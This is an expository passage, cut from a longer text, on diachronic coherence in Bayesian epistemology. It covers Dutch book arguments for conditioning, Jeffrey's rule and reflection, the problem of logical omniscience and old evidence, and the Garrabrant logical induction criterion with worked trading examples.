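An agent's beliefs are the same whether or not a bookmaker knows its plans, but Dutch book arguments still need some limit on what the bookmaker knows. A bookmaker who knows the winner of a race can take money from any bettor, and this doesn't show that the bettor is irrational. A sensible limit is that the bookmaker may know only what the agent knows. The fourth premise is then acceptable for an agent that has chosen its updating rule in advance, so Lewis's argument works against that agent, but not against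 someone like Demski's reader of a proof that P = NP.

### The matching argument for Jeffrey's rule

Brad Armendt published a Dutch book argument for Jeffrey's rule in 1980, and Skyrms published another in 1987. The basic idea is that a bookmaker can exploit a predictable failure of rigidity. Suppose an agent's credence in q given p is 0.90 today and will certainly be 0.95 tomorrow. The bookmaker buys a bet on q today for $0.90, with a refund if p is false, and sells the same bet back tomorrow for $0.95. The agent loses $0.05 if p is true, and a side bet on p again spreads the loss over both cases. But the bookmaker must know in advance which way the conditional credence will move.

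*Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms 2006) gives a version that adds a third day and does not require the bookmaker to predict tomorrow's credences. Today the agent's credence in q is 0.9 given p and 0.2 given not-p. Tomorrow, an experience will change the agent's credence in p without making p certain, and on the third day the agent will learn whether p is true. Skyrms assumes that the experience carries information only about p, so the agent's credence in q on the third day will be either 0.9 or 0.2.

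Suppose that tomorrow the agent's credence in p is 0.8. Jeffrey's rule then gives q a credence of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the agent adopts 0.85 instead, a bookmaker sells it a $1 ticket on q for $0.85 and buys the ticket back a day later, for $0.90 if p is true or $0.20 if p is false. He also pays the agent $0.56 for a ticket that pays $0.70 if p is true. The agent loses $0.09 whether or not p is true.

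The conclusion depends on the assumption that the experience carries information only about p. This assumption fails in the example of the cloth seen under a possibly reddish lamp, because the glimpse also carries information about the lamp. Skyrms agrees with Jeffrey that there is no coherence argument for the rule without the assumption.

Jeffrey's rule isn't enough to protect an agent from a sure loss either. An agent could follow it perfectly and still be certain today that its credence in p will rise from 0.5 to at least 0.6 tomorrow. A bookmaker could then buy tickets on p from the agent at today's price and sell them back at tomorrow's higher price.

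### Expected future credence

Skyrms derives the constraint that this agent violates from a theorem about asset prices. The theorem initially involves no probabilities. In his example, an apple costs $1 today and an orange costs $3. Tomorrow, an orange will cost $1 and an apple will cost either $1 or $2. A trader sells one orange today for delivery tomorrow, spends $2 of the proceeds on two apples and keeps the remaining dollar. Tomorrow, the apples will sell for at least $2, more than enough to buy the orange. According to the theorem, a trader can make a riskless profit like this unless today's list of prices is a weighted sum of tomorrow's possible lists, with no negative weights.

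Tickets on propositions work the same way. If an agent is certain that tomorrow's credence in H will lie between 0.6 and 0.9, then today's must lie in that range too. *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger 2013) lists this as one of three principles that philosophers call reflection. It is the least demanding of the three, and it applies even if the agent has no opinion about which values in the range are more likely.

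An agent that does have such opinions faces a tighter constraint, the martingale property, which requires its current credence in H to equal its current expectation of its future credence in H. The statistician Michael Goldstein published a general betting argument for this in 1983.

Suppose the agent's credence in H is 0.5 today, and it thinks that tomorrow's credence, X, is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. Its expected future credence is therefore 0.6. The bookmaker again offers three bets:

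- Today, the agent sells a $1 ticket on H for $0.50.
- Today, it pays $0.60 for a ticket that will pay X dollars tomorrow. This is a fair price, since 0.5 × $0.90 + 0.5 × $0.30 = $0.60.
- Tomorrow, it buys back the ticket on H for X dollars, which is then its fair price.

The agent gains 0.50 − X from the ticket on H and X − 0.60 from the other, so X cancels and it loses $0.10 whatever it comes to believe. If its expected future credence were below its current one, the bookmaker would reverse both bets.

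Because X cancels, the argument avoids the objection to Lewis's fourth premise. The bookmaker needs to know only the prices that the agent quotes today, including its prices for bets on its own future credence, and not what the agent will believe tomorrow or why. Skyrms thinks such bets may be less problematic than ordinary ones, although some philosophers have been suspicious of probabilities about probabilities. The agent's credence tomorrow will be a plain fact by then, even if nobody ever settles whether H is true.

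The martingale property allows an agent to think that its credence will probably rise. Someone who is 90% confident that a friend's story is true might think a phone call has a 90% chance of raising that figure to 99% and a 10% chance of lowering it to 9%. The average is still 90%. Expecting a rise on average would be a mistake, because the agent would then have no reason to wait before raising its credence.

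### The reflection principle

The martingale property restricts only the average of the credences an agent expects to have later, so an agent can satisfy it while distrusting its future judgment. Suppose a juror has credence 0.5 that the defendant is guilty. She thinks that after the closing speeches her credence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, which averages 0.5. But she knows that speeches sway her too much, so her present credence in guilt is only 0.6 conditional on ending up at 0.9, and 0.4 conditional on ending up at 0.1.

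The reflection principle rules this out. If P is the agent's current credence function and P' is its credence function at some later time, then

P(H | P'(H) = x) = x

for every value x that the agent thinks possible. Averaging over the possible values of x gives the martingale property, so reflection implies it. The juror shows that the converse fails.

Bas van Fraassen proposed the principle in "Belief and the Will" (1984). He compared stating a credence to making a promise. Someone who says "I promise to come, but I probably won't" undermines the promise, and he thought that someone who does not stand behind their future opinions similarly undermines their present ones.

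Van Fraassen also gave a Dutch book argument, which Huttegger notes has the same form as Lewis's. The bookmaker replaces E with the proposition that the juror's credence in guilt will be 0.9. Today he buys a bet on guilt from her for $0.60, with a refund if her credence does not end up at 0.9. If it does, he sells the bet back to her for $0.90, and she loses $0.30. A side bet makes her lose $0.15 whatever her credence turns out to be. This time he needs no special knowledge of how she updates, because the proposition specifies her new credence.

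A coherent radical probabilist does condition in one sense. Skyrms points out that once an agent has credences about its future credences, coherence requires it to change its beliefs as if it had conditioned on what they turn out to be. But propositions about future credences are very different from the reports of sensory experience that C. I. Lewis wanted as foundations for knowledge. The agent also cannot use them to decide what to believe, since it has to form its new credences before it can learn what they are.

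Reflection leaves an agent more freedom than conditioning on E does. In Lewis's example, the agent's credence in H given E was 0.6, but after learning E it could move to 0.8 in some cases and 0.4 in others, depending on what it discovered by thinking further. It must expect an average of 0.6 if E is true, and it must trust each value on the supposition that it will adopt that value. It can't toss a coin between 0.8 and 0.4 to make itself unpredictable to the bookmaker. If it did, it would regard 0.6 as the right credence however the coin landed, and the bookmaker could exploit it with bets that depend on its final credence.

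### Drugs, drink and forgotten dinners

Reflection seems wrong when a person foresees that their judgment will deteriorate. In 1991, David Christensen gave the example of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who suspects they have taken it may expect to be 99% confident in an hour that they can fly. Reflection requires that, conditional on having that confidence in an hour, their credence now that they can fly be 99%. Demski makes a similar point with a pill, and Maher with alcohol. In Maher's example, anyone who satisfies reflection must be sure now that if they became sure, after ten drinks, that they could drive safely, they would be right.

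William Talbott's counterexample, also from 1991, involves forgetting. A person eating spaghetti for dinner is practically certain that they are eating it. In a year, they will have forgotten the meal and will have to go by how often they eat spaghetti, so their credence that they ate it on this date might be 0.1. Expecting to forget the meal is no reason to doubt now what they are eating.

The drug and dinner examples conflict with more than the reflection principle. The diner's credence is nearly 1 today, but they expect it to be 0.1 in a year, which violates the martingale property. It may also violate the condition that today's credence lie within the range of possible future ones. Replacing reflection with either of these principles therefore does not remove the problem. The juror's foreseen bias, however, violates only reflection.

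A bookmaker can make money from all of these people, which has led some philosophers to doubt the betting arguments. Christensen compared earlier and later selves to a married couple. If one spouse has credence 0.5 in rain and the other has 0.7, a bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains from the first for $0.50 and sell it to the second for $0.70, leaving the household $0.20 poorer. This does not show that either spouse is irrational, or that spouses ought to agree. The comparison isn't perfect, since a person often has good reason to treat their later opinions as better informed than their present ones. But that is a claim about learning, and the bookmaker's ability to profit from the disagreement isn't enough to support it.

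Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) describes two responses. Some authors conclude that because reflection is implausible, betting arguments that span different times must be flawed. Others look for a difference that would save Lewis's argument for conditioning but not the one for reflection. Rachael Briggs takes the second approach in *Distorted Reflection* (2009) and proposes a "suppositional test", on which agents who violate conditioning are incoherent, while those who violate reflection may merely doubt themselves. Anna Mahtani objects in *Diachronic Dutch Books* that the test sets too high a standard for coherence, because it classifies some self-doubt as incoherence.

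### Which changes count as learning

Another response keeps the betting arguments but limits what they prove. Skyrms argued in 1990 that reflection distinguishes genuine learning from other changes of belief, and Huttegger develops this idea. Like Ramsey, Huttegger thinks a Dutch book reveals an inconsistency, and he stresses that it does not determine how to repair it. The person who has taken Christensen's drug values the same bet differently at different times, so the Dutch book does reveal a fault, but the fault is in the change of belief that they foresee. If they matched their present credences to their future ones, they would remove the inconsistency, but they would be wrong now as well as later.

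On this view, an agent cannot violate reflection while expecting to form its future beliefs rationally. Van Fraassen (1995) reached much the same conclusion without relying on Dutch books. Huttegger counts forgetting as a mild kind of irrationality in belief, but he doesn't think people should try to avoid it whatever they must give up. A person who kept a record of every dinner might satisfy reflection better but enjoy life less. Maher argues that, under suitable conditions, it is irrational to choose to bring about a change in one's beliefs that violates reflection. Taking the drug voluntarily would then be irrational, but expecting its effects would not.

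The claim that reflection holds for learning may be circular. If "learning" just means a change that satisfies reflection, the claim is true by definition and rules nothing out, so its defenders need an independent account of learning.

Huttegger offers one based on accuracy. Count a proposition as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and measure the inaccuracy of a credence by the square of its distance from that value. The juror can then use her present credences to compare the inaccuracy she should expect from three policies:

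| Policy | Expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|
| Let the speeches move her to 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Ignore the speeches and stay at 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Move to 0.6 when the speeches would have moved her to 0.9, and to 0.4 when they would have moved her to 0.1 | 0.24 |

The speeches would make her less accurate, by her own present standards, than if she ignored them. But her reaction to them carries some information, which she could use by correcting for her bias. Huttegger proves that whenever an agent violates reflection, some correction of this kind lowers its expected inaccuracy. If reflection holds, no rule that adjusts the future credence using only that credence can be expected to improve it.

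Huttegger and Nielsen (2020), in *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation*, add an argument from the value of information. An agent that conditions never expects free information to make its decisions worse. If learning in general should have this property, an agent about to learn should satisfy reflection. The juror fails this test too. After a strong speech for the prosecution, she would pay $0.80 for a bet on guilt, but she now thinks the bet would be worth only $0.60 at that point, so she has reason to avoid the speech.

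These arguments answer the charge of circularity by defining learning as improved accuracy or better decisions and deriving reflection from that. However, both measure improvement by the agent's present credences, which may be bad. Suppose a member of a cult is convinced that outside newspapers corrupt the mind. She expects that reading them would lower her confidence in the cult's teachings, but she wouldn't count that drop as evidence against them. She violates reflection, so by the diagnosis she can't regard reading the newspapers as learning, and she would agree. The principle shows that her present beliefs conflict with the ones she would form after reading, but it doesn't show which are better. Reflection can therefore test whether an agent trusts its future self, but not whether it should.

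People can also have reason to trust their earlier beliefs over their later ones. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, supplements van Fraassen's principle with a backward-looking one for forgetting and other unfavorable changes. In Talbott's example, the person a year later has reason to defer to their earlier self at the table. If they found a diary entry recording their certainty that they were eating spaghetti, they should again become nearly certain that they ate it that day.

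### Whether beliefs have to settle down

An agent's credences in H over many days form a sequence. Skyrms notes that coherence over time requires the agent to regard this sequence as a martingale, which means that the expected value of its next credence, given all its credences so far, always equals its latest one. It follows from a standard theorem that the sequence converges with probability 1.

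A trader could buy a $1 ticket on H whenever the agent's credence falls to 0.4 or below, and sell it when the credence reaches 0.6 or above. Each completed round would earn at least $0.20, and the trader could lose at most about $0.40, by holding a ticket whose price never recovers. But in a martingale no such strategy has a positive expected profit over any fixed period, so the expected number of completed rounds is at most $0.40/$0.20, or two, however long the period is. The agent must therefore give probability 0 to completing infinitely many rounds. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of levels, however close together, and a sequence of credences that does not swing forever between any two levels must converge.

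This proof uses countable additivity, which extends the addition axiom to infinite lists of incompatible propositions. Skyrms points out that allowing infinitely many bets at once would justify this extension, but Bruno de Finetti rejected countable additivity and permitted only finitely many bets. *It All Adds Up* (Zabell, 2002) recovers a version of the convergence result under weaker assumptions that are closer to de Finetti's view and, according to Skyrms, allow a finite number of bets at each time. Radical probabilists can therefore keep convergence without requiring agents to condition on observations.

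The theorem describes what the agent expects, however, and the agent may be wrong. Suppose a Bayesian is sure that a coin lands heads either 1/3 of the time or 2/3 of the time, and gives each hypothesis a credence of 1/2. Each head doubles the odds in favor of 2/3, and each tail halves them. If heads have come up d more times than tails, the credence in 2/3 is

2^d / (1 + 2^d)

The credence is 1/2 when there have been equal numbers of heads and tails. From there, a head raises it to 2/3 and a tail lowers it to 1/3.

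In fact the coin is fair. With probability 1, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often, and after each tie the next toss moves the agent's credence by exactly 1/6, so its credence never converges. Heads will also eventually lead by ten, which puts the credence in 2/3 above 0.999, and later tails will lead by ten, which puts it below 0.001. The agent conditions correctly every time, yet it keeps alternating between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

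None of this contradicts the theorem, which guarantees only that the agent's beliefs converge with probability 1 according to its own prior. Under the agent's two hypotheses, the proportion of heads tends to either 1/3 or 2/3, so its prior gives probability 0 to the proportion tending to 1/2. The agent was coherent in being certain that its beliefs would converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence in worlds that the prior has ruled out.

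Bayesian convergence results therefore usually assume that the agent gives the true hypothesis a credence above 0. Statisticians and computer scientists call this assumption realizability, or say that the prior contains a grain of truth. If it holds, any event with probability 1 under the agent's prior also has probability 1 under the true hypothesis, because any chance of the event failing under the true hypothesis would have lowered its prior probability below 1.

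Even a very small credence in the true hypothesis makes a difference. Suppose the agent gives a fair coin a credence of 0.001 and divides the rest equally between the other two hypotheses. Each pair of tosses that produces one head and one tail multiplies the odds of a fair coin against the other two by 9/8. After 118 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, the agent thinks the coin is more likely fair than not. But this remedy requires someone to think of the missing hypothesis. A coin has an obvious list of possible biases, but the scientist who shifts her confidence to "something I have not thought of" has no such list.

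The fair coin also shows a limit of Dutch books as a test of rationality. A trader could buy a ticket on the 2/3 hypothesis for $0.33 whenever tails lead by one, and sell it for $0.67 when heads next lead by one. The trader would never risk more than the price of one ticket, and with a fair coin the profits would grow without limit. But this isn't a Dutch book, because the profit isn't guaranteed. If the coin favored tails, the trader might be left holding a worthless ticket. A Garrabrant inductor, however, fails its test if a trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk, so its prices have to converge whatever the world turns out to be like.

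## Why learning from computation is not conditioning

The betting arguments for the martingale property and the reflection principle assume that an agent's credences are coherent each day, which is difficult for an agent that learns by computing.

If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then the claim that it is a 7 is true in every possible case, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A coherent agent cannot be more confident of a claim than of something the claim implies, so it must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives the claim a credence of 0. Coherence therefore requires certainty of every logical and mathematical truth, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

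A logically omniscient agent already has credence 1 in every logical truth, so it has nothing to learn by computing. Conditioning on a proposition E with P(E) = 1 changes no credences, since P(H | E) = P(H) for every H. An agent that has credence 0.1 that a digit has a certain value, and moves to 1 after calculating it, has learned something, but its earlier credences were incoherent.

In the Dutch book against that agent, a bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on the digit for ten cents, and the agent loses 90 cents in every possible case. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted, the bookmaker only has to know a logical fact that the agent does not. A bookmaker who knows only what the agent knows could not plan this bet. An agent that prices A and not-A at $105 together can find its mistake by adding the two prices, but an agent that misprices the digit of pi has to compute it to find the mistake.

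In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a 1967 paper reprinted online, Hacking (2012) considers a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit even if the computation cost more than the prize.

### Old evidence

Logical omniscience also causes trouble for the Bayesian account of science. In 1915, Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians cannot explain why this counted as evidence for the theory. Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* gives the standard definition, on which evidence E confirms a theory T for a person if P(T | E) is greater than P(T). But Einstein was already certain of E, so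 the two probabilities were equal and the anomaly could not confirm his theory.

One reply is to ask what would have happened if Einstein had not known about the anomaly. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, thinks some version of this approach can explain why the anomaly is still good evidence today, even though it no longer changes anyone's mind. But this approach cannot explain why Einstein's confidence actually rose in 1915.

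Garber himself thinks Einstein's confidence in his theory rose because he discovered that it implied the anomaly. Someone who builds a theory to fit a known fact gains no confidence from deriving that fact, because they already knew the theory would yield it. A logically omniscient agent is in this position with every theory it considers. Garber finds it absurd to treat logical ignorance as irrational but not empirical ignorance. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above a million should be no worse than not knowing how many volumes are in the Library of Congress.

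### Implications as extra propositions

Garber first considers letting an agent be incoherent until it discovers that a hypothesis h implies the evidence e. The agent would then set its credence in e given h to 1 and adjust its other credences to restore coherence. He rejects this partly because the agent could restore coherence by raising its credence in h, lowering it or leaving it alone, and the rule doesn't determine which. The rule also fails on old evidence. If the agent is already certain of e, its credence in e given h is already 1 and it has nothing to adjust.

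Garber proposes instead to treat "h implies e" as a separate proposition with no internal structure. The agent's list of possible cases then includes some in which "h implies e" is false, even if h does imply e. He also requires the agent to give credence 0 to any case in which h and "h implies e" are both true but e is false. He proves that an agent can meet this requirement and still be uncertain about almost every implication.

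In his numerical example, the agent is certain of e and has these credences:

| | h implies e | h does not imply e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The agent's credence in h is 0.4. When it discovers that h implies e, it conditions on the left-hand column, and its credence in h rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. So Garber can treat a logical discovery as ordinary conditioning by an agent that was coherent throughout.

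The result depends, however, on how the agent filled in the table. If the top row were 0.08 and 0.32 and the bottom row 0.32 and 0.28, the credences in h and in "h implies e" would again be 0.4 each, but the discovery would lower the credence in h to 0.2. Sometimes it should. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey imagines discovering that a theory of acupuncture implies the correct value of the gravitational red shift, an effect in physics. This should count against the theory, because it is probably inconsistent and therefore implies everything. Jeffrey points out that discovering the implication supports h exactly when the agent thought h more likely to imply e if h was true than if it was false. In Garber's table those probabilities are 75% and about 17%.

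Garber's agent must also be certain of every truth-functional tautology in its language, meaning every sentence that is true in every row of its truth table. A table for 30 basic propositions has over a billion rows. Yet the agent may know too little logic in other respects, because Garber's condition allows it to be certain that h implies e and that e implies f while giving "h implies f" a credence of 0.1. Garber acknowledges that the condition does not guarantee that these propositions behave like implications. He also needs the agent to have had a credence in the relevant proposition beforehand, as does the defender of conditioning in the jelly bean example.

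Glymour agreed, in a sense, that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters. But he thought the interesting question was what kind of connection makes evidence relevant, and that changes in credence were at best a by-product.

### Possibilities a person has not ruled out

Others changed the standard of coherence. Good proposed a weaker standard for limited reasoners in 1950, and Hacking proposed another in 1967. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses a person money in every possible case, and Hacking counts a case as possible if the person hasn't ruled it out by observation or reasoning. Selling the ticket on the digit of pi for ten cents is then not a Dutch book, because the seller had not ruled out the other digits.

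Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops this idea. In one of his examples, a person has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact the sentence "A or B". The requirements on their credences grow as they work out how the sentences are related:

| What the person has worked out | Combinations of true and false still open | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
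| Nothing | 8 | None |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | C at least as probable as A and as B, and at most as probable as their sum |
| A and B also exclude each other | 3 | C exactly as probable as the sum of A and B |

The person may never have had a credence in the proposition "C is the sentence 'A or B'". Pettigrew compares this to the experiences for which Jeffrey devised his rule, because in both cases people can rule out possibilities without learning a proposition they had considered before.

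For such cases Pettigrew defends a rule called superconditioning. The person's credences must be a weighted average of the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) in the possibilities they consider open. When they rule out some possibilities, they drop those weights and rescale the others to sum to 1. Suppose they know that C is "A or B" and have credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. If they learn from a truth table that A and B are not both true, their credences become 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. Pettigrew proves that a person who plans to update in any other way is open to a Dutch book over the possibilities they recognize.

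In this example the credences allow only one set of weights, but often they allow many. Suppose a person has credence 1/2 in each of A, B and C, and then notices that C is "A or B". Superconditioning allows at least two responses, depending on the weights. If the weights were 1/2 on all three being true and 1/2 on all three being false, the credences stay the same. If they were 1/4 on each of the three cases in which exactly two are true, and 1/4 on none being true, the person rules out the case in which A and B are true but C is false. The credence in C then rises to 2/3, and the credences in A and B fall to 1/3.

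Hacking's approach may seem to excuse laziness, since a person who never thinks has ruled out very little. Pettigrew, following Hacking, answers this objection with Good's theorem on the value of information. A person should work something out whenever the expected improvement to their later decisions outweighs the time and effort it takes. An ideal agent that could reason without time or effort would therefore have to be logically omniscient.

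But the expected benefit depends on the credences the person already has. Suppose there is a $10 prize for naming a remote digit of pi. Someone with credence 0.1 in each digit values a guess at $1, so computing the digit is worth up to $9 to them. Someone who is 99% sure, for no reason, that the digit is 9 would value a guess at $9.90 and pay at most ten cents to compute it. If neither has ruled out any digit, both meet Pettigrew's requirements, so the theory cannot identify the second person's mistake.

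The logician Haim Gaifman (2004) and others instead model reasoning with limited resources. According to Pettigrew, these accounts limit the length of the deductions a person can carry out, or restrict their reasoning to a simplified language. Garrabrant and colleagues object to the general strategy of relaxing coherence until the agent has a proof, because it leaves open what the agent's credence should be before then. Mathematicians often have to judge how likely an unproved claim is. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, but they had no rule for how much to raise it.

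### What a good method would have to do

With no agreed solution, Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that various writers had wanted from a method of reasoning under logical uncertainty. One is that a computer must be able to carry out the method, which excludes a 2013 proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues that no algorithm can even approximate.

A second property, coherence in the limit of unlimited thinking, goes back to work by Gaifman in 1964. Garber had considered treating coherence as a goal in this way, but thought it would leave little to say about a rational person's beliefs at any particular time, because the theorems of probability would apply only at the end of inquiry. Meeting this concern requires showing that the agent's beliefs are good in some other respect before then.

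The statistician L. J. Savage suggested in 1967 that if an agent knows nothing that bears directly on a claim, its credence should match how often similar claims are true. If it has no efficient way to predict a remote digit of pi, for example, its credence that the digit is a 7 should be about 10%. This explains what is wrong with being 99% sure that the digit is a 9. But Garrabrant and colleagues say that the property is difficult to state formally, because the agent needs some way to decide which claims are similar.

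The last relevant property is what Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues call self-knowledge in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). It requires a good reasoner to be aware of what she knows. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed this in 1962, but it may be too demanding, since it is unclear where the chain of knowing that one knows should stop. If an agent is a program, its credences are outputs of a computation, so it can be logically uncertain about them too.

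No method can have all 17 properties. Gaifman also wanted an agent's credence in a generalization about numbers to approach 1 as the agent sees all of its instances, but no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues give up Gaifman's requirement. They designed their method only to be computable and to satisfy a weaker ban on Dutch books, which considers only bookmakers with limited computing power, and proved that ten of the other properties follow. They say it is unclear whether the method solves the problem of old evidence.

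### A new reason to give up conditioning

Jeffrey's reasons for giving up conditioning came mainly from perception. The person who sees the cloth by candlelight can't put what they learned into a sentence and condition on it. An agent computing a digit of pi can state exactly what it learns, but coherence required it to be certain of that sentence all along.

Jeffrey knew that logical discoveries can change people's minds. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he extends Garber's treatment of old evidence and has people condition on propositions about what a theory implies. For example, he argues that Newton could take the fact that his theory implied the truth about the tides as support for it, even if he didn't yet know what that truth was. So Jeffrey treated these discoveries as something conditioning could handle once suitable propositions were added, not as a reason to abandon conditioning.

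Computation supplies such a reason because one can know a rule without knowing its results. David Lewis's argument for conditioning assumes that the bookmaker knows how the agent will update. Suppose the agent is a program, and both the agent and the bookmaker have read all of its code. They know its updating rule completely, but if they haven't run the program, they may not know what credence it will assign to the twin prime conjecture after a week of work. The bookmaker cannot set bets now to exploit that later credence without doing the computation first, and if he does it, he knows something that the agent does not.

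This does not apply to every computation. An agent about to calculate one digit can list the ten possible results and plan its response to each, so arguments like Lewis's and Pettigrew's still constrain it. They no longer do when the agent would have to do the thinking to make the plan. A mathematician could have planned to become certain of the twin prime conjecture if someone proved it, but to plan a response to a partial result like Zhang's, she would have had to anticipate the result and work out how much it supports the conjecture.

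Jeffrey's framework cannot be applied unchanged to agents that learn logic by computing, because it requires credences to be coherent at each moment. His justification of both conditioning and his own rule relies on the old credences and the new ones each being coherent. He also considers someone with credence 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B who discovers that A and B are logically incompatible. The two credences add up to 1.1, so the person must change at least one of them. But A and B were incompatible before anyone discovered it, so if coherence covers all logical facts, the person's credences were already incoherent. An agent that learns logic by computing will normally have such credences during its inquiry, and it needs a standard for judging them before it finds the contradiction.

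## The test a Garrabrant inductor must pass

Garrabrant and colleagues judge such a reasoner by treating its credences as prices and asking how much money a trader with limited computing power could make at those prices. They call the resulting standard the logical induction criterion.

### Prices and proofs

A pricing is a computable function that assigns every sentence of a formal language a rational price from 0 to 1. A share in a sentence costs that many dollars and is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A market is a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day. The definition allows very bad markets, including one that prices both "1 + 1 = 2" and "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 90 cents forever.

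Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner filling in a spreadsheet of credences, with one row for each sentence and one column for each day. It has to write them out because the framework distinguishes what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out, such as a digit of pi it has not yet computed.

A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D1, D2, D3, ..., each containing every sentence in the previous set. In the standard example, Dn contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner receives these theorems day by day and tries to assign accurate probabilities to other theorems well before they appear.

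A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is propositionally consistent with Dn if it makes every sentence in Dn true and obeys the truth tables for "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives. Truth tables don't depend on what a basic sentence such as "1 + 1 = 2" means, so some consistent worlds make that sentence false until the deductive process settles it. Two basic sentences φ and ψ can be true or false in four combinations. If Dn contains "φ or ψ" but nothing else that bears on them, three remain.

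These worlds resemble the cases that Hacking counts as possible because a person has not ruled them out. In Garrabrant induction, however, the deductive process rules worlds out, so the reasoner can't keep a world possible by refusing to think.

### Trades

A trading strategy for day n is a rule that takes the prices up to and including day n and determines how many shares to buy or sell. It has the form

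T = c + ξ1φ1 + ξ2φ2 + ... + ξkφk

where each ξ is a number of shares, negative for a sale, and c is the cash term. If Pn(φ) is the price of φ on day n, then

c = −(ξ1Pn(φ1) + ξ2Pn(φ2) + ... + ξkPn(φk))

For example, suppose φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and a strategy buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ. It pays $1.20 and receives $0.60, so the trade is −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. Its value in a world is the value of this expression when each true sentence equals 1 and each false one equals 0.

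| World | Value of the trade |
|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | $0.40 |
| Only φ true | $2.40 |
| Only ψ true | −$2.60 |
| Both false | −$0.60 |

Replacing the sentences with their prices instead gives exactly zero for every trade, so by the reasoner's own credences that day, no trade is better than any other.

The number of shares can depend on the prices. One of the paper's strategies compares φ with "not not φ", which has the same truth value as φ in every consistent world. It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in proportion to the gap between their prices. If the prices are 40 and 60 cents, it buys 0.2 shares of φ for 8 cents and sells 0.2 shares of "not not φ" for 12 cents. The holdings cancel out, leaving a profit of 4 cents in every consistent world.

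A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program, given n, outputs the strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The program is therefore allowed more time on later days.

### Exploitation

On day n, a trader has some cash, or a debt, and some shares from all its trades so far. The plausible values of its holdings are their values in the worlds that are propositionally consistent with Dn. Over all days together, they form the set

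{ W(T1 + T2 + ... + Tn) : n ≥ 1 and W is consistent with Dn }

where W(...) is the value of the holdings in world W. The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. A Garrabrant inductor is a market that satisfies the criterion, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists for every deductive process.

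In the first example in "Logical Induction", the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Suppose the sentence first appears in D20. On day 19, some plausible worlds still make it false, and in those worlds the trader has spent $9.50 on worthless shares. From day 20 onwards, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader has gained 50 cents on each share. It is $10 ahead on day 20 and $50 ahead on day 100. The trader exploits the market because its plausible losses never exceed $9.50 while its gains grow without limit.

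If the deductive process never proved or refuted the sentence, the same purchases would not exploit the market. Worlds in which the sentence is false would remain plausible, and in those worlds the trader's losses would grow by 50 cents a day without limit.

The second example shows why the definition values a trader's holdings in plausible worlds instead of waiting for shares to pay out. Suppose that "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is provable alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5. Before the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, both sentences may be false, and the trader may have lost its $5. Once it appears, at least one sentence is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead, even though the deductive process will never prove φ or ψ individually. If the trader can keep buying at these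 prices, it exploits the market.

The lower bound excludes traders that make money only by taking ever larger risks. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys 10 shares of a sentence when the price is low and sells them when it is high, then repeats this with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. If it buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, it earns $22 over the first two rounds, but the third batch costs $400. In a plausible world where the sentence is false, its holdings are then worth −$378, and later batches risk larger losses. The trader could limit its losses by never holding more than one share.

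*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, defines the criterion as the condition that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. This is accurate if "profit" includes gains on paper in worlds that the deductive process has not ruled out.

### Why trades must be continuous

The number of shares a strategy buys or sells must vary continuously with the prices, so an arbitrarily small change in price cannot cause a jump in the order. Without this requirement, a trader could leave the reasoner with no safe price. Suppose a trader buys one share of a sentence if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, so that it trades at every price. When it buys, it gains more than 50 cents if the sentence is true, and when it sells, it gains at least 50 cents if the sentence is false.

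A market with no safe price does not always lose money, because the trader may be wrong. But a formal language can express sentences about the market's own prices. One such sentence is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents, and the trader wins on that sentence at every price.

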